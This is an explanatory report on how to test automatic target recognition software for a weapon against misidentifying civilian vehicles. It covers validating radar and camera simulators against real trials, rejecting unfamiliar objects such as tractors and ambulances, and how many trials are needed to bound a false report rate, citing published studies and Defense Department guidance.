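Radar simulators start with a 3D model of a vehicle, give each surface a material and calculate how radar waves bounce off it. An exact calculation takes too long for thousands of images, so most simulators approximate the physics. They also simplify the scene. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes simulated ground as flat, with no rocks, plants or changes in soil, and simulated vehicles as free of dents and dirt. A test on such ground leaves out most of the clutter that causes false reports.

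To make synthetic camera images, developers usually place 3D models in a game engine or other rendering software, which adds lighting and weather. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that synthetic images tend to have less variation in fine texture than real ones. Eker (2024) found that a detector's accuracy on each class of vehicle was correlated with the number of polygons in the 3D model of that class. If the launcher model is much more detailed than the truck model, any difference in the detector's accuracy on the two may partly reflect the extra detail.

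Generative models can make convincing photographs from written descriptions without a 3D model, but the pictures don't always match the descriptions. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, prompted one for an armoured vehicle partly hidden by boulders and seen from the front at an angle. The picture did not match the requested viewpoint or concealment, and many others defaulted to frontal or slightly angled views. A tester who trusted the descriptions would overestimate how many hidden vehicles the test contained. Giving the generator an outline from a 3D model improved control of the viewpoint, but this requires building the 3D model first.

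### Training on synthetic images and testing on measured ones

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to study the difference between simulated and measured radar images. It pairs about 1,300 measured images of ten military vehicle types with simulated copies. The 3D models used in the simulation closely match the real vehicles, which removes many of the ordinary reasons for a mismatch between the two sets of images. Even so, a network trained only on the simulated images did far worse on measured images than a network trained on measured images.

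Later methods seemed to close most of the gap. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks entirely on SAMPLE's synthetic images and reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on the measured ones. But *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's accuracy fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable test.

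SAMPLE is an easy test in several ways. It shows each vehicle from less than a quarter of the possible directions and leaves out the views from straight ahead, behind and the sides. Its makers also shifted the measured images to line up with the synthetic ones. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* criticises this shift because it requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

Camus and colleagues made their own test harder by using ordinary 3D models from the internet and measured MSTAR images from all directions. They compared two simulators, both developed by the French company Scalian, where several of them work. MOCEM looks for the simple shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and corners, while Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle. In a second study, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset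 with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, changed only the simulated ground. The table shows how often software trained on each set correctly identified measured vehicles:

| Synthetic training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM (2025) | 80.6% |
| Salsa (2025) | 86.4% |
| Both simulators (2025) | 87.9% |
| Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground (2026) | 77.9% |
| Salsa, flat ground (2026) | 79.4% |
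| Salsa, one of nine kinds of rough ground (2026) | 82.3 to 86.4% |
| Salsa, all nine kinds together (2026) | 87% |

Switching between two simulators changed accuracy by almost 6 percentage points, although both used the same 3D models and much of the same physics. Ground roughness had a similar effect, and a test planner might not think to specify it.

The averages also hide large differences between vehicles. In the 2025 study, the software trained on both simulators correctly identified 99 per cent of bulldozer images, but it labelled 20 per cent of T-72 tank images as T-62s. That confusion matters little to a weapon that may attack either. It also misidentified about 16 per cent of the images of a ZIL-131 truck, which is more worrying because all but one of the other available labels were for combat vehicles. Like other closed-set results, this figure isn't a false report probability.

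Fokkinga and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs. They trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on 449 real photographs. The scores are mean average precision, with a maximum of 100:

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
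| Real, generated and rendered | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The "generated only" row still depends on real photographs, because the generator learned from them. When the researchers trained the detector only on 2,250 images rendered from 3D models, it scored 26.6, less than half its score with 120 real photographs. But adding the rendered images to those 120 photographs raised the score by about 15 points. Synthetic images can therefore be very useful for training and still differ from real ones in ways that affect the detector.

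### Testing on simulated images

The researchers got those results by testing on real images, so the results don't directly show how wrong a simulated test would be. For the 2026 radar study, Camus and colleagues also made simulated versions of the 3,203 measured test images and ran the software trained on all nine kinds of ground on both sets. Its accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent on the simulated images and about 87 per cent on the measured ones. A tester with only the simulated images would have reported an error rate of 6.4 per cent when the measured rate was about 13 per cent. The researchers had altered the simulated images to make them harder, so the unaltered ones would probably have been more misleading.

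That software was trained on images from the same simulator, which made the simulated test easier. A simulated test could be too hard for software trained on measured images, because the synthetic images would differ from its training images.

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues tested two general-purpose detectors on real road scenes and simulated versions of them. One simulated set copied five German street videos frame by frame. For the other, the researchers rebuilt a Dutch junction in a game engine and matched its light and rain at four different times. They concluded that simulation can approximate real performance, but that without real data for comparison, it is hard to show that a particular simulation does so. They left buses out of the simulated junction because the real frames contained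 so few. This made the comparison fairer, but the simulation couldn't be used to measure how often the detectors misidentified buses.

They also describe SHIFT, an earlier driving dataset in which changes in weather and light reduced detection scores much as they did in real footage. But detectors did best under clear skies in the simulation and under overcast skies in reality. A simulation can therefore match the general trend but get the easiest condition wrong.

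### Validating a simulator

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for simulations that replace required live data in operational tests. Verification checks that the simulator does what its designers intended, and validation checks how well it matches the real world. Accreditation is the operational test agency's official decision to accept the simulator for a particular use. Guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, requires the agency to do its own assessment first.

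The manual requires the agency to set its acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. For the launcher-hunting munition, the agency might require the simulated and real false report probabilities to agree within 2 percentage points for each common kind of truck. Testers then predict the results of a real trial, run the trial and use the differences between the predicted and actual results to improve the simulator.

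To make a fair comparison, testers should reproduce each real encounter, with the same vehicle, angle, distance, ground and weather, and run the same software on both versions. Comparing averages isn't enough. Suppose the software misidentifies 36 of 400 civilian trucks on captive flights, and testers reproduce all 400 encounters in two simulators:

| Trucks misidentified | Simulator A | Simulator B |
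|---|---|---|
| In reality and simulation | 24 | 3 |
| Only in reality | 12 | 33 |
| Only in simulation | 4 | 25 |
| In neither | 360 | 339 |

Both simulators give an error rate of 7 per cent, close to the real rate of 9 per cent. Simulator A reproduces two thirds of the real errors, but Simulator B reproduces hardly any, so its rate is close only by luck. Testers can also examine the 12 real errors that Simulator A missed. If most of those trucks were covered in mud, the testers know what to fix. They then need new trials to check the improved simulator, because it has been adjusted to fit the old ones.

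The comparison supports the simulator only for conditions like those in the trials. The Department of Defense doesn't allow accreditation until validation is complete for the "intended domain or region of the operational envelope", meaning the range of conditions in which the system will operate. If all 400 trucks were on dry desert roads in daylight, the agency should reject a simulated error rate for wet farmland at night.

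The manual allows testers to simulate enemy equipment when no real example is available, but without one they can't fully validate the simulated target. They can still check the parts, as the manual recommends, by comparing the simulated sensor's output with real images of other vehicles and the 3D model with photographs of the launcher. These checks are useful but weaker than a trial with the launcher itself.

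### Correcting a large simulation with a small real sample

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends analysing live and simulated results together. One way is to run a large simulation and use the paired trials to correct it:

corrected rate = S + (r − s)

S is the error rate in the large simulation, r is the real rate in the paired trials, and s is the simulated rate in the same trials. Statisticians call this a prediction-powered estimate.

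Suppose testers run Simulator A on 20,000 more trucks and the software misidentifies 1,200, or 6 per cent. In the paired trials, the real rate was 9 per cent and the simulated rate 7 per cent, so the simulator understated the rate by 2 percentage points. The corrected rate is 6 + (9 − 7) = 8 per cent.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the simulator and reality disagree. Testers score each pair as 1 if the software misidentified only the real truck, −1 if it misidentified only the simulated one, and 0 otherwise. If v is the variance of those scores, n the number of pairs and N the number of extra simulated encounters, the 95 per cent margin is about:

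1.96 × √(v/n + S(1 − S)/N)

For Simulator A, v is 0.0396 and the margin is 2.0 points. If Simulator B had also given 6 per cent in the large run, the results would compare like this:

| Estimate | False report probability | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 real encounters alone | 9.0% | ±2.8 points |
| Corrected with Simulator A | 8.0% | ±2.0 points |
| Corrected with Simulator B | 8.0% | ±3.7 points |

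Simulator A makes the 400 real encounters about as informative as 800 would be alone, but adding Simulator B makes the estimate worse than using only the real encounters. The uncorrected simulation would give an estimate of 6 per cent with a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points, but that margin does not account for any difference between simulation and reality.

A more general version, called a control variate, gives the simulation a weight, w:

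corrected rate = r − w(s − S)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation. With a large simulation, the best weight is roughly the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. It is about 0.8 for Simulator A and 0.02 for Simulator B, so the poor simulator has almost no effect on the estimate.

Both formulas assume that the real encounters are a random sample of the same mix of trucks and conditions as the large simulation. If the simulation includes towns and the paired trials don't, the correction doesn't measure the simulation's error in towns. Testers can make a separate correction for each kind of place, but they need real trials in each.

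The method also works poorly for very rare errors. If simulation and reality agree in all 400 pairs, the formula for the margin includes no simulator error. But at 95 per cent confidence, they could disagree in up to about 0.7 per cent of encounters. A simulated false report probability of 0.1 per cent would be far smaller than this possible error in the simulator, and running another million simulated encounters wouldn't reduce that error.

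### Rare scenes and shared blind spots

Simulation is most valuable for scenes that testers can't stage. They can't fly a live munition at a launcher parked beside an occupied school bus, and few programmes could afford to fill a town with military vehicles. Developers of automated cars use simulation for similar reasons. Simulation is also fast. Salsa produced 21,600 radar images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, so testers could cover hundreds of combinations of weather, angle and concealment. Testers can also change one condition while holding the rest fixed, which is almost impossible outdoors.

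Synthetic data can be better evidence than a small real test. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a study by van Breugel and others in which synthetic test data improved estimates of performance on groups with few real examples. Testers would learn very little about how a weapon handles fuel tankers from a range trial with two of them, and could learn more from a well-validated simulation.

The main objection is that the software's designers and the simulator's builders may overlook the same things. If neither group thinks of milk tankers, the software won't learn to reject them and the simulated test won't include any. Even if the simulation includes the right objects, both groups may make the same assumptions about how those objects look. In the 2026 radar study, software trained on one kind of simulated ground was about 93 per cent accurate on new simulated images with the same kind of ground,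 but its accuracy fell by almost 4 percentage points on average when the ground was different.

The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulators partly to keep the evaluation separate from the developers' goals. A second simulator can expose errors in the first, as the gap between MOCEM's and Salsa's results shows. But those two used the same 3D models, so an error in the models, such as a wrongly shaped turret, would have appeared in both. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a simulator and a trial.

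Real images chosen by someone outside the programme are a better check. Camus and colleagues report similar results on a second measured dataset, which covered different vehicles, used a different radar and was new to the team making the simulations. They argue that measured images are more useful for adjusting simulators and validating software than for training. But keeping real images out of training can weaken a detector. Fokkinga and colleagues greatly improved theirs by adding a few real photographs, so a programme with only 24 photographs of a launcher has to decide how many to keep for testing.

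Testers can also look for gaps in the simulator by flying the weapon's sensor along ordinary roads in the intended area and listing every object it passes. If 30 of the first 400 objects have no counterpart in the simulator's library, the simulated error rate doesn't cover them, no matter how closely the simulator matches reality for the other 370.

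## Testing against civilian objects absent from training

If a survey team finds an object on the road that is missing from the simulator's library, such as a tractor, an ambulance or a lorry carrying a drilling rig, the software has probably never trained on it either. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from changes in weather or background. A truck in the rain looks different but still belongs to a class the software was trained on, whereas a tractor is a new class for which the software may have no correct label. An open-set test includes objects from new classes and scores whether the software rejects them.

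### Why the software names a known class

Most classifiers give every known class a score, then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the classes are launcher, tank and farm truck, and a tractor scores 4, 1 and 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "launcher" gets 54.6 out of 60, or 91 per cent. The share is this high, even though the tractor looks only slightly like a launcher, because it looks even less like a tank or a farm truck.

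A real launcher might score 14, 11 and 11, which also gives 91 per cent because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that the result shows which known class fits best, but not whether any of them fits well.

Software that searches a whole scene doesn't have to assign every object to a known class, because it discards anything that scores below a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes two possible errors with an unknown object. The software can report it as a known class or ignore it. Ignoring a tractor would be dangerous for a self-driving car, but it is the right result for a weapon.

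### Four ways to reject an unknown object

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. Developers run the software on known objects, record the top share for each, and choose a threshold that most of them pass. The software labels anything lower "unknown". Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, call this the most popular approach. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the software would accept the tractor as a launcher.

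A second method measures how far a new object is from the classes the network was trained on. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and developers average the features of each class's training images to find that class's centre. The software rejects a new object if its features are too far from the nearest centre.

The energy score uses the total that softmax divides by:

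energy = −ln(e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + …)

The tractor's energy is −4.1 and the launcher's is −14.1. *Face-trace* (2026), which traces artificial faces to the programs that made them, uses the standard rule of accepting low energy and rejecting high energy. With a threshold of −10, this rule would reject the tractor and accept the launcher, although softmax gave both the same confidence. The rule fails for some unfamiliar objects because their raw class scores are no lower than those of familiar objects.

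OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the softmax calculation. Developers find the centre of each known class and fit a statistical curve to the distances between that centre and the class's farthest training examples. For a new object, the curve gives the probability that it is too far from the centre to belong to the class. OpenMax reduces the class's score accordingly and adds the difference to "unknown". If "unknown" has the highest probability, the software rejects the object. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applies this method to radar range profiles, which record the strength of the echo along the line of sight.

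All four methods detect unknown objects by how they differ from known ones, so they are weakest when an unknown object resembles a known one. Zhao and colleagues note that both confidence and distance become unreliable where the features of known and unknown classes overlap.

### Measuring rejection

Testers should fix the weapon's correct report probability, say at 80 per cent of launchers, and measure the share of unknown civilian objects that the software declares to be targets. This share is the false report probability for unknown objects at that setting.

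Researchers usually report the share of unknown objects that the software accepts as any known class when it is set to accept 95 per cent of known objects. Suppose it accepts 300 of 1,000 unknown objects, labelling 260 of them farm trucks and 40 launchers. The research measure is 30 per cent, but only the 4 per cent labelled launchers are in danger of attack. The two measures can rank systems differently, so testers need to know how the accepted objects were labelled as well as how many there were.

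Many papers report only the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Here it is the chance that the software rates a random known object as more familiar than a random unknown one, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so it can rank a method higher even if that method does worse at the threshold a tester would choose. In a test on bird species by Chen and colleagues, a plain confidence threshold had an AUROC of 85 per cent and ViM, a method that looks for features that don't fit the general pattern of known objects, had 83 per cent. But when each was set to accept 95 per cent of known birds, the confidence threshold also accepted 82 per cent of the unknown ones and ViM only 62 per cent.

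### Unknowns that closely resemble known classes

Chen and colleagues concentrated on unknown objects that the classifier was at least 90 per cent confident it recognised. These are especially dangerous where a system sends only doubtful cases to a person. The researchers' own method, EGUR-A, checks whether an object is close enough to examples of the particular class that the classifier has proposed, and combines that with a check similar to ViM's. They adjusted all the methods to reject the same share of known objects:

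| Photographs | Known objects rejected | Confident unknowns accepted: confidence threshold | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| Everyday objects | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

EGUR-A had the lowest figure each time, but a munition with the aircraft setting would reject 70 per cent of launchers. With the everyday-object setting it would reject fewer, but it would still accept a third of the confident mistakes. The tests used ordinary photographs of classes chosen for their similarity, so the percentages don't predict how a weapon would treat tractors.

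On the aircraft photographs, a stronger network raised the share of known aircraft that the software correctly identified and accepted from 10 to 50 per cent, but it also raised the share of confident unknowns accepted from 48 to 87 per cent. The comparison did not hold the rejection rate for known aircraft constant, so part of that increase may come from a more permissive setting. It still shows that better recognition of known objects can't replace an open-set test.

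### Gaps in a reference library

Shaya tested a related problem, in which the software has trained on a vehicle but not on images of it from the current angle. Shaya trained the networks to recognize 40 civilian vehicle types from ATRNet-STAR. Thirty types had training images from both the test angle and another angle, and ten had images only from the other angle. Shaya rotated the groups so that each type was in the group of ten once, and kept the number of training images per type constant.

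| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy when all 40 types lacked the test angle | Accuracy on ten missing types when the other 30 had it | Images of missing types labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At a gap of 45 degrees, adding training images from the test angle for most vehicles, 30 types in all, cut accuracy on the remaining types by more than half. Shaya suggests that the network learned to associate the look of that angle with those 30 types. It labelled only 1.5 per cent of the remaining types' images as a different remaining type.

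The network had still seen each missing type in 230 training images from the other angle. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. The network also had no "unknown" label, so a rejection method might have caught some of the errors.

A weapons programme is likely to photograph launchers from every angle and civilian trucks from only a few. If the same effect occurs there, the software will tend to label a truck seen from steeply above as a launcher. Comparing the angles photographed for each class would reveal this risk before any flight.

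### Results on radar and infrared images

Open-set scores depend heavily on which class is unknown. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained software on two of three kinds of ship in satellite radar images and tested whether it could reject the third. The table gives the best AUROC for each case:

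| Unknown ship | Sharper images (about 1.5 m) | Coarser images (about 20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 63% | 58% |
| Fishing vessel | 66% | 84% |
| Tanker | 88% | 58% |

A tester who held out only tankers from the sharper images would have reported 88 per cent and missed the other five results. Even these figures are optimistic, because each is the best of six networks and four rejection scores, chosen after the test. For tankers in the sharper images, softmax confidence reached at most 43 per cent, worse than guessing.

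In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) trained software on five vehicle types and tested it on three others, using the US Army's infrared and visible images distributed by DSIAC. They chose the types at random three times. They measured how well the software told unfamiliar types from familiar ones, using a score called AUROC. On infrared images, the score for softmax confidence fell from 94 per cent at 1,000 metres to 86 per cent at 3,000. OpenMax fell from 94 to 87 per cent, and their own method from 96 to 88. Only two of the eight types, a pickup and a sport vehicle, were civilian, and the scores combine them with the military vehicles.

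This problem is worse in a common radar test, which includes no unfamiliar civilian objects. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) follows earlier work in training on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle classes and treating the other three as unknown. Those three, the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, are all combat vehicles, while the truck and the bulldozer are among the known classes. The test therefore measures whether software rejects unfamiliar combat vehicles, which a weapon might be allowed to attack.

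The paper also reports that methods better at recognising known vehicles were better at rejecting unknown ones, but Awais and colleagues found no such link. With their sharper images, accuracy on known ships was lowest when tankers were left out of training, yet tankers were the easiest unknown ships to detect.

*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025), a study with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used a more suitable design. It divided vehicles into targets, non-targets that the software was trained to reject, and non-targets that appeared only in the test. The system combined 25 networks trained on simulated radar images and 250 measured images. Its AUROC was 95 per cent, and it correctly identified 92 per cent of target images when it didn't have to reject anything. When the test included unknown vehicles and a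 rejection threshold, overall accuracy fell to 74 per cent, largely because the system labelled many of the unknown vehicles as one of two target types.

Flynn and colleagues derived that threshold from the same kind of curve they used to calculate the AUROC. Weapon testers should make developers fix the threshold before the unknown objects appear, since nobody can adjust it in the field for objects they don't know about.

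### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn to match images with written descriptions. A developer can add "ambulance" or "combine harvester" to such a model's list of labels without collecting any pictures, which should help it recognize civilian objects missing from the training set.

But a vision-language model still labels objects from a list of names. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that these models often misclassified objects whose names were not on the list. Adding more and more names did not fix this, and made the models worse at their task and at handling unknown objects.

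General-purpose models have done poorly on images taken from above. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 80 kinds of object. The best, OWLv2, found about a quarter of the objects, and 69 per cent of its detections were wrong (the paper calls this the false positive rate). Another model, Grounding DINO, found 218 of 86,558 objects when given all 80 names to look for, and 2,650 when given only the names of objects present in each image. A weapon would not have those names in advance. The models had trained mainly on photographs taken at ground level, so one trained on aerial images might do much better.

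Newer models still have this problem. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 vision-language models and variants on 91 concepts and found that even the latest did badly on some of them. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports very good rejection of unknown objects in ordinary photographs when they were very different from the known ones, which is the easier case. In early tests on MSTAR's radar images, Shaya found that features from CLIP and from SARCLIP, a radar version, did much worse than networks trained for the task.

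Liezenga and colleagues had more encouraging results on military camera images, where YOLO-World, a detector that accepts written labels, did better than the ordinary YOLO models without extra training. But they merged military and civilian vehicles into one class, so the results show only that YOLO-World was better at finding vehicles and people. A vision-language model may be a useful second check on camera images, but it needs the same open-set test as any other software. Testers can't be sure which objects are new to a model trained on the internet, so they should at least include many whose names are not on the list of labels it is given.

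### Choosing the unknown objects

Testers can start by listing the civilian objects in each region where commanders might use the weapon, including common loads and coverings. Entries can come from vehicle registrations, farm machinery dealers, fire brigades, utility companies and residents. Surveys with the weapon's own sensor should cover different seasons, because a combine harvester may leave its barn for only three weeks a year.

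Testers should then group similar objects into families and hold out a whole family at a time. If the software has trained on milk tankers, a fuel tanker tests only whether it can handle a new member of a familiar family. Removing every tanker from training gives better evidence about how it will handle kinds of vehicle that nobody thought to include. The developers can retrain without tankers, then restore them and remove farm machinery, and repeat this for each family. Testers should keep the results for each family separate.

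This procedure tests several slightly different versions of the software, but the version for use in combat will have trained on every family, so it needs its own sealed test set. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* proposed keeping the labels of radar test images secret. In an open-set test, the choice of objects has to stay secret too, because developers who know that the test includes ambulances can add ambulances to the training set. People outside the programme should choose the objects, ideally including someone who knows the region and someone who has investigated civilian harm.

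A programme can't test everything equally, so it helps to rank objects by how much they resemble a target and how much harm an attack would do:

| | Less harm | More harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles a launcher** | Unattended trailer loaded with pipes | Fuel tanker, fire engine with a ladder |
| **Looks quite different** | Parked hay baler | Ambulance, school bus |

As with decoys, the testers should judge resemblance in images from the weapon's own sensor. The top right cell deserves the most trials, but the bottom row needs some too. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied software that flags unfamiliar features in medical images. The software was usually worse at catching subtle features when their colour or appearance differed from the part of the image that mattered for the diagnosis. Nobody has shown that vehicles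 produce the same effect, but the finding is a good reason not to test look-alikes alone. Including a random sample of the regional list would guard against the testers' assumptions about what the software will misidentify.

### Estimating what the list has missed

A list can't show how the software will treat objects that aren't on it, but testers can estimate how many types are missing. One method is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Two teams survey the same region independently. If the first lists 60 types of object, the second lists 50, and 40 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

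60 × 50 / 40 = 75 types

Together the teams have listed 70 types, so about five are missing. The calculation assumes that every type is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to miss the same rare or seasonal vehicles, which makes the estimate too low.

A discovery curve plots the number of different types found against the number of objects logged. It rises quickly at first, then flattens as new types become rare. Its slope at the end is roughly the chance that the next object will be of a new type, and a simple formula, known as the Good–Turing estimate, gives that chance:

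chance of a new type = types seen exactly once / objects logged

If a survey logs 2,000 objects and 12 types appear only once, the estimated chance that the next object belongs to a type the survey never found is 0.6 per cent. Because so few types appear only once, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. At 0.6 per cent, a munition searching 50 square kilometres with ten objects per square kilometre would encounter about three objects of types missing from the survey.

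Nobody has measured the false report probability for those three objects, and it could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. If the programme's limit for all civilian objects is 0.1 per cent, the software would have to reject at least five in six of the unlisted ones, even if it never misidentified anything on the list. The tests with whole families held out are the best evidence of whether it can reject that many.

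The estimates also depend on how finely the surveyors divide objects into types, and they apply only to the traffic surveyed. War changes that traffic, so a peacetime survey would not find a bus with steel plates welded over its windows or a farm trailer carrying a family's furniture under a tarpaulin.

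## How many trials are enough, and what automated driving has learned

Suppose a programme has surveyed a region and decided that its software may declare no more than 0.1 per cent of civilian objects to be targets. It still has to decide how many objects to test the software on. If the software rejects all 200 trucks in a range trial, its actual probability of a false report could be zero, but it could also be 1 per cent, because software with that error rate would get through 200 trucks without an error about 13 per cent of the time.

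### The rule of three

If the software misidentifies each false target with probability p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want the highest p that is still compatible with a clean run at 95 per cent confidence, which is the p that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

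p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system makes no misidentifications in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. With 200 error-free trials the bound is 1.5 per cent, and to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 the programme needs about 3,000. The 95 per cent means that software with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the 3,000-trial test at most about one time in 20, not that software that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being better than that.

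Good software can fail such a test too. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, the chance of at least one error in 3,000 trials is 26 per cent. A programme can reduce that risk by planning a longer test that allows a few errors:

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that software with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
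| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 5 | 10,510 | over 99% |

The programme has to choose a row before the test starts. If testers plan for 3,000 trials but extend the test to 4,740 after one error and to 6,300 after a second, software with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 9 per cent chance of passing at one of the three stages.

The same rule applies to area. To support the claim that a munition will attack no more than one civilian vehicle per 1,000 square kilometres, testers need to search about 3,000 square kilometres in captive flight without a false declaration, for example in 60 searches of 50 square kilometres each.

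Three thousand clean trials may not be enough for the mission. In an area with ten false targets per square kilometre, a false report probability of 0.1 per cent gives a false target attack rate of 0.01 per square kilometre, and the launcher-hunting munition would have about a one in four chance of attacking the wrong object on each search. Reducing that chance to about 3 per cent would require a false report probability of 0.01 per cent, which would take 30,000 clean trials to demonstrate.

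### Repeated views of the same object

The rule of three counts independent trials, and video frames are not independent. If the software correctly rejects a truck in one frame, it will probably reject it in the next, so the second frame adds little. For n frames in clips of k frames each, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same clip, a standard correction is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

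If a test uses 3,000 frames from 100 clips of 30 frames, and the correlation between frames within a clip is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The effective sample is then about 194 frames, and the bound is about 1.5 per cent. Treating all 3,000 frames as independent would give a bound of 0.1 per cent.

Longer clips barely increase the effective sample size. Doubling each clip to 60 frames raises it from 194 to 197, while filming another 100 clips of the original length raises it to 387.

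The correlation is hard to measure when a test produces no errors to compare. Testers can estimate it from the software's scores or from the errors of an earlier version, but neither estimate is certain to be right. The cautious choice is to count each clip as one trial, which gives a bound of 3 per cent here.

Even that is too generous if several clips show the same vehicle. If software rejected all 573 of MSTAR's images of its one ZIL-131 truck, carelessly applying the rule of three to the images would give an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the error rate. Counting the truck as a single trial, the exact formula gives 95 per cent. With five trucks, all rejected, the bound would fall to 45 per cent. For a claim about a kind of vehicle, the number of different vehicles usually matters much more than the number of images.

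### Choosing where to spend the trials

In stratified sampling, testers divide the expected encounters into groups, choose how many trials to run in each, and weight the results by how often each group will occur in use. In the earlier invented example, towns account for half of all encounters and most of the errors, and the weighted average error rate is 3.2 per cent. If testers run only 300 of their 3,000 trials in towns because towns are awkward to fly over, the margin of error on that average is about 1.3 percentage points. If they run 2,400 there, it is about 0.5. Testers get the most precise average by running most trials where encounters are common and results vary most, and they may need a small pilot test to find out where.

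Importance sampling takes this further. Testers draw the cases they expect to cause errors far more often than those cases occur in use, then correct for it by weighting each result:

weight = probability of the case in use / probability of the case in the test

Suppose fuel tankers make up 1 per cent of the vehicles on a road and the software misidentifies 5 per cent of them. In 3,000 encounters with ordinary traffic, testers would see about 30 tankers and one or two errors, too few to measure the error rate precisely. If they make half the test vehicles tankers, they can expect 75 errors in 1,500. To correct for the extra tankers, they weight each one by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Tankers then contribute 75 × 0.02 / 3,000, or 0.05 per cent, to the overall false report probability, and 75 errors are enough to make that estimate fairly precise.

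The drawback is a poorer estimate for everything else. Each of the other 1,500 vehicles has a weight of 1.98, so a single misidentified farm truck would more than double the total. Even if the software misidentified none of them, by the rule of three its error rate on these vehicles could still be up to 0.2 per cent. This test therefore could not show that the software meets an overall limit of 0.1 per cent. Importance sampling is efficient only when testers already know where the errors are. It is most useful in simulation, where extra trials cost almost nothing, provided the simulator has been checked against real trials.

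Results from adversarial tests can't go into either calculation, because nobody knows how often such cases will occur in use.

### When earlier evidence counts

A programme that already has 2,000 clean trials may ask to run only 1,000 more. Bayesian statistics allows this by counting earlier evidence as completed trials. A tester who begins with no evidence and treats every error rate as equally likely gets almost exactly the rule of three, so the method alone does not reduce the number of trials needed.

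Counting all 2,000 is reasonable if the software, sensor and threshold are the same, the objects came from the same population, and developers did not use the results to adjust the software. The programme must also count every earlier test, including those with errors. If the conditions were only similar, testers can count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. At half weight, the 2,000 old trials would count as 1,000, and the programme would need 2,000 new ones. No formula gives the right fraction, so someone has to justify it, preferably before seeing the new results. The fraction is hardest to justify when the software has changed, because even a small change can create errors that no earlier version made.

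### The mileage problem in automated driving

The same calculation applies to driverless cars, but with a much lower error rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

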